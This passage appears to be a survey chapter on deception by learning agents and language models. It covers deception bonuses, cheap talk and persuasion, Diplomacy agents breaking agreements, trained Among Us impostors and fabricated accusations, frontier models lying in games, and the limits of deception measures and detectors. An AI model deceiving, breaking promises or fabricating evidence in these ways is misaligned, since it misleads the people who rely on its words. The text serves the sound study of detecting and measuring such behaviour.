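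When an observer already knows the agent's role, the observer's belief does not change, so the bonus is zero and the agent has no reason to keep disguising its role.

If the observer knows the agent's policy and sees the same situation, the average bonus can't be positive. Suppose the agent has only two actions, and one has the probabilities in the first row. The other action then has a probability of 0.4 under the true role and 0.8 under the other role, and earns a bonus of 0.41. On average, the agent earns 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 0.41 = −0.08. It can raise this to zero by behaving the same in both roles.

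To earn more, the agent needs an observer that expects the wrong policy or misjudges what the agent has seen. Aitchison and colleagues focus on the second case, in a game where players see only part of the map. For example, suppose a player whose secret role is to kill a general fires at the general with another player nearby. If the other player does not know that the shooter can see the general, the shot may not give away the shooter's role. The probabilities in the formula must therefore reflect what the observer thinks the agent would do, given what the observer thinks the agent has seen. A neural network learns to estimate these probabilities during training, when its estimates can be checked against the other agents' actual predictions. The agents do not need this network after training.

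### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues tested the bonus in a game they designed, Rescue the General. Four blue players know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and kill him. One neutral green player earns points by harvesting trees. Only the red player can see other players' roles, and only when those players are in view. Nobody can talk, so players have to judge each other by how they move and shoot.

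Blue gains up to 10 points for a rescue, and red loses 10. A killing does the reverse. If time runs out, red gains 5 and blue loses 5. Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs per group and 300 million interactions per run. Only one group's red players received the deception bonus, which was set to make up about a quarter of their total reward.

| | No bonus | Red player gets the bonus |
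|---|---|---|
| Probability blue players gave to true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red player's score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those for blue's beliefs overlap, so this evidence that the bonus misled blue players is only suggestive. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew only its own role and the number of players in each role would score 0.659. They conclude that the deceivers left blue players worse informed than if they had seen nothing, but 0.659 lies within both intervals. The right baseline is also uncertain, because calculating it directly for one red, one green and four blue players, with the same geometric average, gives only about 0.45.

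The improvement in red's score is statistically clearer but small, and it appeared only at the end of training. If every game had ended in a rescue or a killing, the scores would mean that red won about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. Blue players took longer to learn a winning policy against the rewarded deceivers, but eventually did about as well against them as against the others.

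Aitchison and colleagues also calculated the bonuses players would have earned if everyone had been eligible. Blue players behaved honestly, as expected of players who need to recognize their teammates. Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive, but green players became increasingly deceptive without being rewarded for it. The researchers suspect that red players were imitating green ones, which made blue players hostile to anyone who looked green.

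The calculated bonus measures an action's likely effect on beliefs, so it cannot show that green players acted in order to hide their role. Ward's test for intention could help. Researchers could fix the blue players' behaviour so that it no longer depended on how likely the others seemed to be green, then check whether green players still learned the disguise.

### Whether payoff alone teaches deception

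Aitchison and colleagues leave open whether red players failed to learn deception because it helped little in this game or because it was hard to discover. The rewarded players scored better, which suggests that discovery was at least part of the problem, since ordinary training had missed a better policy. But the bonus might have helped in another way, such as by making red players try a wider range of actions. Training another group with an equally large bonus unrelated to beliefs would help separate these explanations.

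In simpler settings, an agent can learn to deceive from payoff alone. In the one-step war game, Sahbane and colleagues' unshielded agent learned to disguise weakness without a deception bonus, because the disguise brought an immediate reward. In Rescue the General, a red player that reveals itself may suffer for it only much later, which makes it harder to learn which action caused the loss.

Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, gave a deceiver more immediate feedback. A robber has secretly chosen one of several exits from a city. At each step, a police officer sends reinforcements to the exits, and the robber loses reward for any recently sent to the exit it chose. The robber also loses reward the longer it takes, so it cannot wander indefinitely. Both agents learn by trial and error, and Mareddy and Maity report that the robber learned to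 mislead the officer while the officer learned to infer the robber's intentions.

The robber's reward has no term for the officer's beliefs, but it is closely tied to them because the officer sends reinforcements where it expects the robber to go. The officer is also easier to mislead than one rewarded only for guarding the true exit, because it earns reward for sending reinforcements to an exit when the robber moves closer to that exit alone, even if it is a decoy. The experiment shows that a deceiver can learn from the consequences of a false belief, without a separate bonus for causing it, when those consequences come quickly and the target's training encourages it to act on appearances.

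The frontier language models in *When Agents Lie* (2026) often made announcements they already planned to break. This doesn't show that payoffs taught them to deceive, because such models can also learn deceptive strategies from the human writing they are trained on, as the survey *AI Deception* points out.

The survey distinguishes deception that designers program into an objective from deception that emerges in training. It argues that misaligned systems often have an incentive by default to deceive, but that deception also requires the ability to deceive and circumstances that trigger it. The red players without a bonus may have had the incentive and the opportunity to deceive but not learned how. If so, better learning methods or longer training could produce deception in the same game with the same payoffs.

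## Deceiving through messages

Players in Rescue the General cannot talk, so they can deceive others only through moves that also affect the game. A message may have no direct effect on the game or the sender's reward and change only what the listener believes, so the listener needs some reason to take it seriously.

### How much cheap talk can convey

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the amount a rational listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's.

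Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, and every amount from zero to $1 million is equally likely. The finance director wants to grant exactly that amount, but the head wants $100,000 more. If the director believed the exact figure the head reported, the head would overstate the need by $100,000. A director who expected this would subtract $100,000, the head would add more, and the director could no longer infer the need from an exact figure.

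Vague messages can still be honest. Suppose the head says "small" if the project needs less than $300,000 and "large" otherwise. The director grants the middle of the range, which is $150,000 or $650,000. A head whose project needs exactly $300,000 wants $400,000, which is equally far from both grants. She prefers the smaller grant if the project needs less than $300,000 and the larger one if it needs more, so she has no reason to lie.

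In this example, the head can use at most N messages with different meanings, where N is the largest whole number for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × gap < 1,

with the gap between the two sides' wishes in millions of dollars. A gap of $100,000 allows two messages and a gap of $10,000 allows seven. If the gap is $250,000 or more, the head can convey nothing.

The director in this equilibrium knows what each word means, so the head cannot mislead him on average. But his grants miss the project's needs by an average of $145,000. A credulous director who believed exact figures would miss by only about $95,000, because the head would exaggerate by $100,000 at most. In this case, deception harms the credulous director less than vague messages harm the rational one.

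### Persuading a judge who knows the scheme

A sender can achieve more if she can commit in advance to a reporting rule. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced this problem in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion. In their example, which *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to decide correctly. Both initially think the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5, so without a report he acquits everyone.

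The prosecutor's best rule is to report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. She then reports 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants as guilty. Half of the defendants she reports as guilty are guilty, since 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and this is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The judge's probabilities are correct throughout. His belief in guilt is 0.5 after 60% of reports and zero after the rest, which averages to his prior of 0.3. The prosecutor cannot change that average, but she can choose how his beliefs are spread around it. Honest reports would make him certain of guilt in 30% of cases, which is more certainty than he needs to convict. Her rule leaves him less certain of guilt when he convicts, but he convicts more often.

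The rule works only because she is committed to it. In the original example, she chooses an investigation and must report what it finds. If she could say anything after learning the truth, she would call everyone guilty and the judge would ignore her. A judge who takes reports at face value would instead convict everyone.

| Situation | Defendants convicted | Judge's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
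| Rational judge, prosecutor can say anything | 0% | 70% |
| Prosecutor always tells the truth | 30% | 100% |
| Rational judge, prosecutor committed to her best rule | 60% | 70% |
| Judge takes every report at face value | 100% | 30% |

The 60% is the prosecutor's Stackelberg value, the most she can earn with an announced policy. Against the judge who takes her reports at face value, she earns 0.4 more per trial, which corresponds to Ahmadi's deception bonus. That judge would do better to ignore her, while the judge who knows her rule loses nothing on average by listening. Some of the committed prosecutor's reports may still be deceptive under Ward's definition, because when she knowingly gets an innocent defendant convicted, the judge acts as though the defendant were guilty and would have acted differently had he known the truth.

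### Agents that learn what to reveal

In a game this small, the best rule follows from an obedience constraint. Whenever a message recommends action a, the receiver must do at least as well by taking it as by taking any alternative a′:

sum over states of P(state) × P(recommend a | state) × (receiver's payoff from a − receiver's payoff from a′) ≥ 0.

If the prosecutor reports an innocent defendant as guilty with probability q, the constraint for "convict" is 0.3 − 0.7q ≥ 0, so q can be at most 3/7.

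In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) studied agents that must learn such rules by trial and error. The sender sees the whole situation but can only send messages. The receiver sees part of the situation, reads the message and takes an action that determines both players' payoffs.

The sender's messages are nearly random early in training, so the receiver may learn to ignore them. The sender then gains nothing by making them informative, and neither agent can improve by changing alone. To avoid this outcome, Lin and colleagues added a term to the sender's gradient that accounts for how changing the message changes the receiver's action. Computing this term requires access to the receiver's network during training, much as basic LOLA does. They also penalized the sender for breaking a version of the obedience constraint.

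They tested these changes in a game where a professor recommends students to a company. One student in three is strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. Each method ran with at least 15 random seeds.

| What the professor reveals | Professor's payoff | Company's payoff | Methods that learned this |
|---|---|---|---|
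| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | Ordinary gradient and new gradient, both without the penalty |
| The truth | 1/3 | 1/3 | DIAL, a method designed for cooperative agents |
| Recommends all strong students and just under half the weak ones | Nearly 2/3 | Just above 0 | Ordinary gradient and new gradient, both with the penalty |

The penalty produced this result, not the new gradient. Without the penalty, the agents reached the outcome predicted by cheap talk theory, because a professor who wants every student hired cannot say anything credible. With it, the professor behaved as if committed to a rule. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn persuasion when the designer restrains the sender, but it does not show that a selfish sender would learn such restraint from its own payoff.

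The new gradient made a difference in a longer game, in which the receiver moves around a small grid looking for a green apple it cannot see. The sender sees the whole grid and is rewarded when the receiver reaches a red apple instead. The sender earned less when Lin and colleagues let the receiver see more of the grid. In the professor's game, they could also make the sender more honest by strengthening the penalty or requiring that the receiver gain more from listening.

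A receiver that plans ahead can resist persuasion. The company could refuse to hire even recommended students for a while, giving up small gains now to force more honest letters later.

### Persuasion in ordinary language

Real recommendation letters contain more than a rating of "strong" or "weak". Li and colleagues used language models as sender and receiver, so that the sender could write a full letter or present evidence to a court. They represented each strategy as a prompt, such as an instruction about tone or how much detail to include, and did not retrain the models.

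The method starts with a few prompts for each player and estimates the payoffs for every pairing. It calculates an equilibrium among those prompts, asks a language model to propose a better prompt for each player, and adds the proposals to the pool. This repeats until no new prompts appear. To represent commitment, the method shows the receiver the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its messages. It again penalizes the sender for messages the receiver would do better to ignore.

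Each message was first converted to one of two extremes, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend", so that the results could be compared with the known solutions. The models learned the expected mixture of lies and honest reports. After ten rounds, exploitability, which measures how much the players could still gain by changing their strategies, had fallen to about 0.1. Results were slightly worse with unrestricted text.

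Li and colleagues also had the same two players meet repeatedly, with the receiver remembering their past encounters. The sender was fairly honest at first, then learned that lying increased its reward. As it lied more, the receiver retaliated, and the sender eventually settled on a fairly low rate of lying. The receiver's memory seems to have restrained the sender, as one would expect if the receiver can refuse to follow a signaling scheme that benefits it too little.

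Removing the obedience penalty greatly changed how often the sender lied, but removing the commitment had little effect. This is surprising because commitment separates persuasion from cheap talk. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender in repeated play needs a reputation for credibility even without commitment. The penalty may also have been enough to stop the sender from lying too much, as it was for Lin's professor.

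These experiments provide little evidence about whether language models deceive on their own initiative. The models tended not to hide information, so the researchers had another model rate how well each message obscured the truth and asked the sender to revise it. Removing this step barely changed the final results, but the search for better prompts still rewarded senders for persuading.

### Making and breaking agreements in Diplomacy

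A message can also be a promise. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. One player's army can support another's attack, so agreements are valuable, but nothing forces anyone to keep them.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) starts with agents that had learned Diplomacy from human games and reinforcement learning but could not communicate, and gives them two ways to make structured agreements. In one, two players can agree not to attack each other that turn. In the other, they agree on the exact moves both will make. An agent decides what to propose or accept by simulating the next turn with and without the agreement.

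The first negotiating agents always kept their agreements and assumed that others would too. Those that made peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents, and those that agreed on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often.

Negotiators that trusted their partners to keep agreements were easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues built a "simple deviator" that makes agreements as these negotiators do but then chooses its move as if it had made none. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, looks for its own best move, and breaks the agreement if doing so gives it an advantage. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as the trusting negotiators.

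Both kinds of deviator choose agreements exactly as an honest negotiator would, so neither makes a promise in order to mislead. The conditional deviator considers breaking an agreement only after making it, and then exploits its partner's false expectation. A definition of deception that requires intent might not count the promise as deceptive, while one based on the partner's loss would.

CICERO, a Diplomacy agent from Meta that negotiates in ordinary language, broke agreements. Its developers trained it on a "truthful" subset of the data and trained it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey of examples, points out that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must be kept later. The survey found both insincere and broken commitments in transcripts of CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, conspired with Germany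 to trick England.

### Punishing a broken promise

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. One agent refuses to make any more agreements with a player that has broken one with it. The other, a sanctioning agent, keeps its own agreements but tries to hurt the offender for the rest of the game. It chooses moves that maximize

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning,

with α set to 1. Refusing further agreements greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. Sanctions worked better, and when most players used them, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents.

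A smarter deviator might wait for a better moment to break an agreement. The researchers built one that keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from a breach exceeds one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate falls below another. They tuned both thresholds against six sanctioning agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each combination.

| Result for the tuned deviator | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
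|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions almost eliminated both breaches of agreements and the advantage gained from them. Betrayal may not explain the high win rate after a breach, because the deviator waited until it was in a strong position and might have won many of those games anyway.

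This deviator learned only two numbers, and the networks that chose its moves stayed fixed. An agent that could retrain its whole policy might avoid the sanctions more effectively. The sanctioning agents could not learn at all. Punishing reduces the punisher's own reward, so an agent that could adapt might stop punishing or begin breaking agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives and concluded that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations that carry over from game to game, could help keep agents honest.

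### Spotting a deceptive proposal

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect deceptive proposals before the recipient acts on them, whereas sanctions begin only after someone has broken a promise. The program extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses CICERO's estimates of future reward to calculate three differences.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support. The numbers here are illustrative.

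| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's reward if it accepts, minus its reward under its own plan, if Austria keeps its word | 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 |
| Switch | Italy's reward after accepting if Austria keeps its word, minus its reward if Austria does not | 0.26 − 0.12 = 0.14 |
| Edge | Austria's reward from betraying Italy if Italy accepts, minus its reward if Italy follows its own plan | 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 |

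The proposal tempts Italy, exposes it to a loss and lets Austria gain by betraying it. A small neural network combines numerical measures of these three effects with a representation of the message's wording and estimates whether the message is a lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 messages from games between people, in which the senders had marked 80 messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, so its precision was 95% but its recall was only 24%. A baseline in which Llama 3.1 8B judged each message caught 55% of the lies, but fewer than 10% of the messages it flagged were lies.

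The program missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal it could express as moves. It cannot calculate the three differences for such lies, which include false excuses and false declarations of friendship. When the researchers corrected the extracted moves by hand for the other 20, recall rose only to 30%.

The program was less accurate on a larger collection of games that included CICERO. Human reviewers checked whether senders' final moves matched their proposals, and judged 73% of the flagged messages deceptive. This check can misclassify a change of mind as a lie. The three measures can also misclassify honest messages, because they describe opportunity and temptation, which an honest partner can have too. In the program's one false alarm in the first test, Germany could have profited by betraying Russia but kept its word.

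### Prompted language models in Among Us

In the hidden-role game Among Us, most players are crewmates who try to finish tasks, while one or more impostors try to kill the crewmates. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. An accused impostor has to say something because silence may look suspicious.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. The prompts explained the rules and each player's role and goals, but the models received no training in the game. Another language model, Gemini, classified the players' messages.

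About 98% of messages were directives, which are meant to get someone to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next". Factual claims, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of impostors' messages and 0.5% of crewmates'. That difference is hard to trust because Gemini classified all the messages three times and gave the same label each time in only 40.9% of cases.

Deceptive messages were classified more consistently, with the same label in 87.2% of cases. Of these messages, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% were outright falsehoods, 0.7% were omissions, and the rest could not be classified. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages explicit lies but leaves room for ambiguity. That explanation does not fit every model, since the newer models in *When Agents Lie* often announced one action while privately planning another.

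None of the three kinds of deception reliably predicted who won, and neither did the amount of talk. Impostors won more often than crewmates overall, especially when there were several of them, and crewmates did better when their discussions led to ejections. Games with more ejections also contained more evasive messages. The researchers interpret this as a response to suspicion, but those games also have more meetings, so part of the increase may come from players having more chances to speak.

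### Training models to discuss and accuse

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a simplified version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. A crewmate receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, with smaller rewards for completing tasks. It is hard to tell from these rewards whether a particular message helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two more training signals.

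The first teaches crewmates to listen. Between messages, the program asks each crewmate whom it suspects and trains it to give the real impostor a higher probability. The second rewards a speaker for changing those probabilities:

speaking reward = crewmates' total belief in the real impostor after the message − their total belief before it.

If three crewmates suspected the real impostor with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 before a message, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, the speaker's reward would be 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Impostors receive the same reward with the sign reversed, so their training directly rewards them for misleading the crew.

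Before training, crewmates won fewer than 20% of games. Training on the game's rewards alone raised their win rate, but they remained poor at identifying the impostor. The full method doubled the win rate reached with game rewards alone. Most of the additional gain came from learning to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

The untrained model's messages often went off topic. Trained crewmates accused players by name and described things they claimed to have seen, such as someone leaving the room with the body. They made up some of this evidence. The speaking reward depends on whether others suspect the right player, so a crewmate that has correctly guessed the impostor can earn it with a false story. Such a story gives listeners a false belief about what happened but a more accurate belief about who the impostor is, so whether it counts as deception depends on which belief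 one measures.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors and crewmates against each other over several rounds. The impostors learned to copy the way crewmates talked and to accuse someone else when accused. Crewmates who had not seen the killing sometimes believed them. But the crewmates' win rate still settled between 51% and 56%, so the deception did not stop them from cooperating.

These impostors sound more forceful than the evasive ones in Milkowski and Weninger's games, but training may not explain the whole difference. The two studies used different models and rules, and Sarkar and colleagues described the impostors' tactics without counting how often each occurred. Their untrained impostors made some counter-accusations against strong crewmates, probably by imitating the messages they had just read, so training strengthened a tactic the model could already produce.

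Because the trained impostors earned a separate reward for moving suspicion away from themselves, their behavior also does not show what they would learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers could train two groups of impostors from the same model, one with only the reward for winning and the other with both rewards, and compare how often each group lies.

When all the crewmates learned together, training sometimes produced a strategy in which every crewmate stayed silent during discussions and voted out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This strategy won almost every game at first, but it would have failed against an impostor that also kept quiet. Keeping one crewmate's policy fixed prevented this strategy, because the others had to work with a partner that still talked.

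## Measuring deception

The trained impostors in Sarkar's version of Among Us seemed to deceive more than the untrained ones, but nobody counted how often either group did. Researchers can measure deception by how far the target's beliefs end up from the truth, how much payoff the target loses, how often the agent says something false or breaks an agreement, or how deceptive a judge thinks the agent is. These measures can give conflicting results even for a very short conversation.

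### One conversation, several scores

Suppose a seller knows that a house has a garage, that its street is not quiet, and that it has a basement, written as (1, 0, 1). A buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of "garage", "quiet street" and "basement", so her total error, the sum of the gaps between her beliefs and the truth, is 1.5. The seller truthfully tells her that the house has a garage and falsely tells her that the street is quiet, and she raises her probability for each of those claims to 0.9. Her total error is still 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.5.

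Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure they call belief misalignment:

(total error after the conversation − total error before it) / number of messages from the speaker.

Here it is zero, because the true message cancels the false one. But the buyer still believes something false, and that may be the belief she acts on. Suppose viewing the house is worth 1 to her if it has the one feature she needs and −1 if it doesn't, and she stays at home when in doubt.

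| Measure | Score for this conversation |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | (1.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0 |
| Average movement of beliefs per message | (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4 |
| Buyer's loss if she needs a quiet street | 1 |
| Buyer's loss if she needs a garage | −1 (a gain) |
| False messages | 1 of 2 |

Squaring the gaps before adding them would detect the lie, because the error would rise from 0.75 to 1.07. Weighting each fact by its importance to the buyer's decision would come closer to measuring the harm, but the researcher would have to know what the buyer needs.

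Abdulhai and colleagues call the average movement of beliefs "deceptive regret". This measure differs from the payoff-based regret in the 2024 definition, and it does not depend on whether beliefs move towards the truth or away from it. In one of their examples, an honest seller corrects a buyer's two false beliefs over three replies. Belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly indicates that the seller is informative. But deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range, because the buyer changes her mind several times during the conversation.

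### Belief misalignment in four kinds of dialogue

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measures on simulated conversations between two language models, a speaker with private information and a naive listener that was not told to suspect anything. The speakers were eight versions of GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier. A judge model that knew the facts scored each conversation, and a language model estimated the listener's beliefs after every message.

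| Task | Messages the judge called deceptive | Belief misalignment, rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| A seller invites a buyer to view a house | 36% | 0.42 |
| A nutritionist advises a patient on gaining energy | 12% | 0.41 |
| A charity worker asks for part of a $2 bonus | 17% | 0.51 |
| Two agents divide books, hats and balls | 40% | 0.36 |

Twenty people rated 15 dialogues from each task on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5. The abstract mentions five existing measures, but the paper defines only four.

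| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Deception rating: the judge's average score from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count: share of messages with false information | 0.61 |
| Deception count: share of messages the judge called deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |

With 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance. A measure that does not use the truth matched human ratings almost as well as one based on it, so agreement with those ratings is weak evidence that a measure detects false beliefs.

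The best-known result is that the models deceived in about 26% of turns, even with seemingly benign instructions. That figure matches the average of the judge's deception counts, not belief misalignment. The paper also gives a rate of 43% for models trained on human feedback, but this looks like an average misalignment score, which would not be a percentage of turns.

A misalignment score of zero does not mean that the listener's total error stayed the same, either. In the house task, the raw scores ran from about −1 to 0.5 before rescaling. If the rescaling was linear, a listener with no change in total error would score 0.67. The average score of 0.42 would then mean that buyers usually ended the conversation closer to the truth than they began it.

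The scores are still useful for comparing models on the same task. The effect of instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) depended on the task. In the house task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.20 before tuning and 0.67 after, but in the nutrition task, the smaller Llama's score fell from 0.44 to 0.13. Across all four tasks, the six instruction-tuned models averaged 0.41 and the two untuned ones 0.43.

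A measure of deception should rise when researchers tell a model to lie. In the item-division task, the score rose for six of the eight models, with the largest increase, from 0.16 to 0.47, for the smaller instruction-tuned Llama. In the house task, however, telling models to lie lowered the scores of four, and telling them to be honest raised the scores of five. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest overcompensated with caveats. Errors in estimating the listener's beliefs could also produce this pattern.

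One of the paper's examples shows how such errors arise. A donor starts with the false beliefs that a charity has a dedicated team and has already helped 100 children, and the charity worker never corrects them. Abdulhai and colleagues present the resulting score of 0.25 as evidence that their measure detects omissions, but these two beliefs add nothing to the score because the donor held them from the start. The score comes entirely from the estimate of the donor's beliefs after the final message, in which the donor suddenly stops believing in the community kitchen that most of the conversation was about.

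In the other example, a patient wants to eat more protein and rejects four other ways of gaining energy. The nutritionist's first reply discusses only protein. The model then estimates that the patient believes none of the other four works, which exactly matches his preferences. The estimate seems to reflect what he wanted rather than what he believed.

Researchers who train the target themselves can avoid this problem by designing its network so that it outputs the target's beliefs, as the players' networks do in Rescue the General. Even then, a speaker that leaves an existing false belief unchanged scores zero.

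### Training a model on the measure

Because belief misalignment is a number, a designer can also use it as a reward. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues from the house task. They first used supervised training to make it predict the next line of a conversation. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each conversation for task success, low misalignment or both. They tested the resulting models on 2,400 held-out pairs.

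| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training only | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Larger Llama, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |

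KTO learns from examples marked as good or bad. The reported 77.6% reduction in deception is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 under PPO. The percentage means little because the zero point is arbitrary, but the fall is large compared with the other differences in the table.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that this did not significantly reduce task performance, yet the task reward fell by about a quarter. The model rewarded only for task success lost just as much, so the training method may be responsible rather than the push for honesty. Supervised training on filtered dialogues kept almost all the task reward and achieved more than half of the reduction in deception.

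The researchers also tested the model with the measure they had trained it on. A model can learn to produce good belief estimates without leaving a real listener better informed, particularly if the estimates have systematic errors. A separate measure would be a better test. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses one for agents that must explain the consequences of their own hidden actions. A language model later scores their confessions, fabrications, misdirections and excuses about motive, and the agents never receive these scores as labels.

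### When lies don't change the payoffs

A researcher who measures deception by the target's losses need not know the target's beliefs, but must know what it would have earned without the deception. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which this loss is surprisingly small. Four language models choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in a room, 1 point each to two that share, and nothing to larger groups. An agent that chooses the fourth, a "death room", loses 1 point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and the others do not know that anyone is informed.

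Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times against the same mix of opponents. They acted deceptively in 73% of runs, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. When the informed agent openly named the death room, at least one uninformed agent still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of the other runs. The uninformed agents' payoffs would therefore be a poor measure of whether the informed agent had been honest.

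The rules explain part of this, because four agents that take one room each will always put someone in the death room, whether or not anybody lies. The uninformed agents also doubted honest warnings. Those that questioned a warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that did not. When Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew which room was dangerous, the share of honest runs with a victim fell from 88% to 0.4%. The target's loss thus depended as much on whether it believed the speaker as on what the speaker said.

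*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 10,101 participants that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, which helps separate the effect of talking to the model from the effect of a one-sided case.

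### Counting false statements and broken promises

Behaviour is easier to observe than beliefs, but the measured rate of deception depends heavily on what counts as deceptive. The 73% in Four Bridges includes silence and luring, in which the informed agent proposes the death room to another player without necessarily saying anything false about it. Casey and colleagues placed only one of the 392 runs in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Counting only that category would give a deception rate of 0.3%. In the version where everyone knew that somebody was informed, the category grew to 42 runs, mostly because agents denied having the information when asked.

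The measured rate of deception also depends on the unit of counting. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents that bid for contracts, reports the share of sessions with at least one falsehood, the number of deceptive claims per session and the share of turns with deceptive content. If an honest agent has a 5% chance of making an innocent error in each turn, it will say something false in about 40% of ten-turn sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

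A researcher must know what an agent believed to distinguish its lies from its errors. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks this for customer-service agents in 112 cases. A neutral question first confirms that the agent knows what a customer is entitled to. The test then adds an incentive to deny the customer's claim and records whether the agent does so. Ignorance cannot explain a denial, provided that the agent's belief stays the same when the incentive is added.

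That condition can fail. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They suggest that the prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its false answers were closer to honest mistakes than to lies.

Broken promises are simpler to detect, because the researcher only has to compare an announcement with an action. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games and found that the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same opportunities, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. Most models usually did not acknowledge the breach in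 their reasoning. In *When Agents Lie*, by contrast, models wrote their own announcements and often planned to break them.

A count of broken promises treats betrayal and mutual benefit alike, so Shi and colleagues sort each broken promise by whether it helps the agent and whether it helps the group, assuming everyone else keeps their word. They divide the number of each kind by the number of scenarios that offered an opportunity for it. In some of the games, every broken promise that helps the agent hurts the group, while in others none does. Without this adjustment, a model could look considerate only because its games gave it no chance to be selfish.

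### Asking a judge

A judge can consider the whole context, including misleading statements that are literally true, but in practice judges miss many of these. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a shop's support agent selling a laptop without a touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing the laptop has one, but the judge's deception count and rating are both zero.

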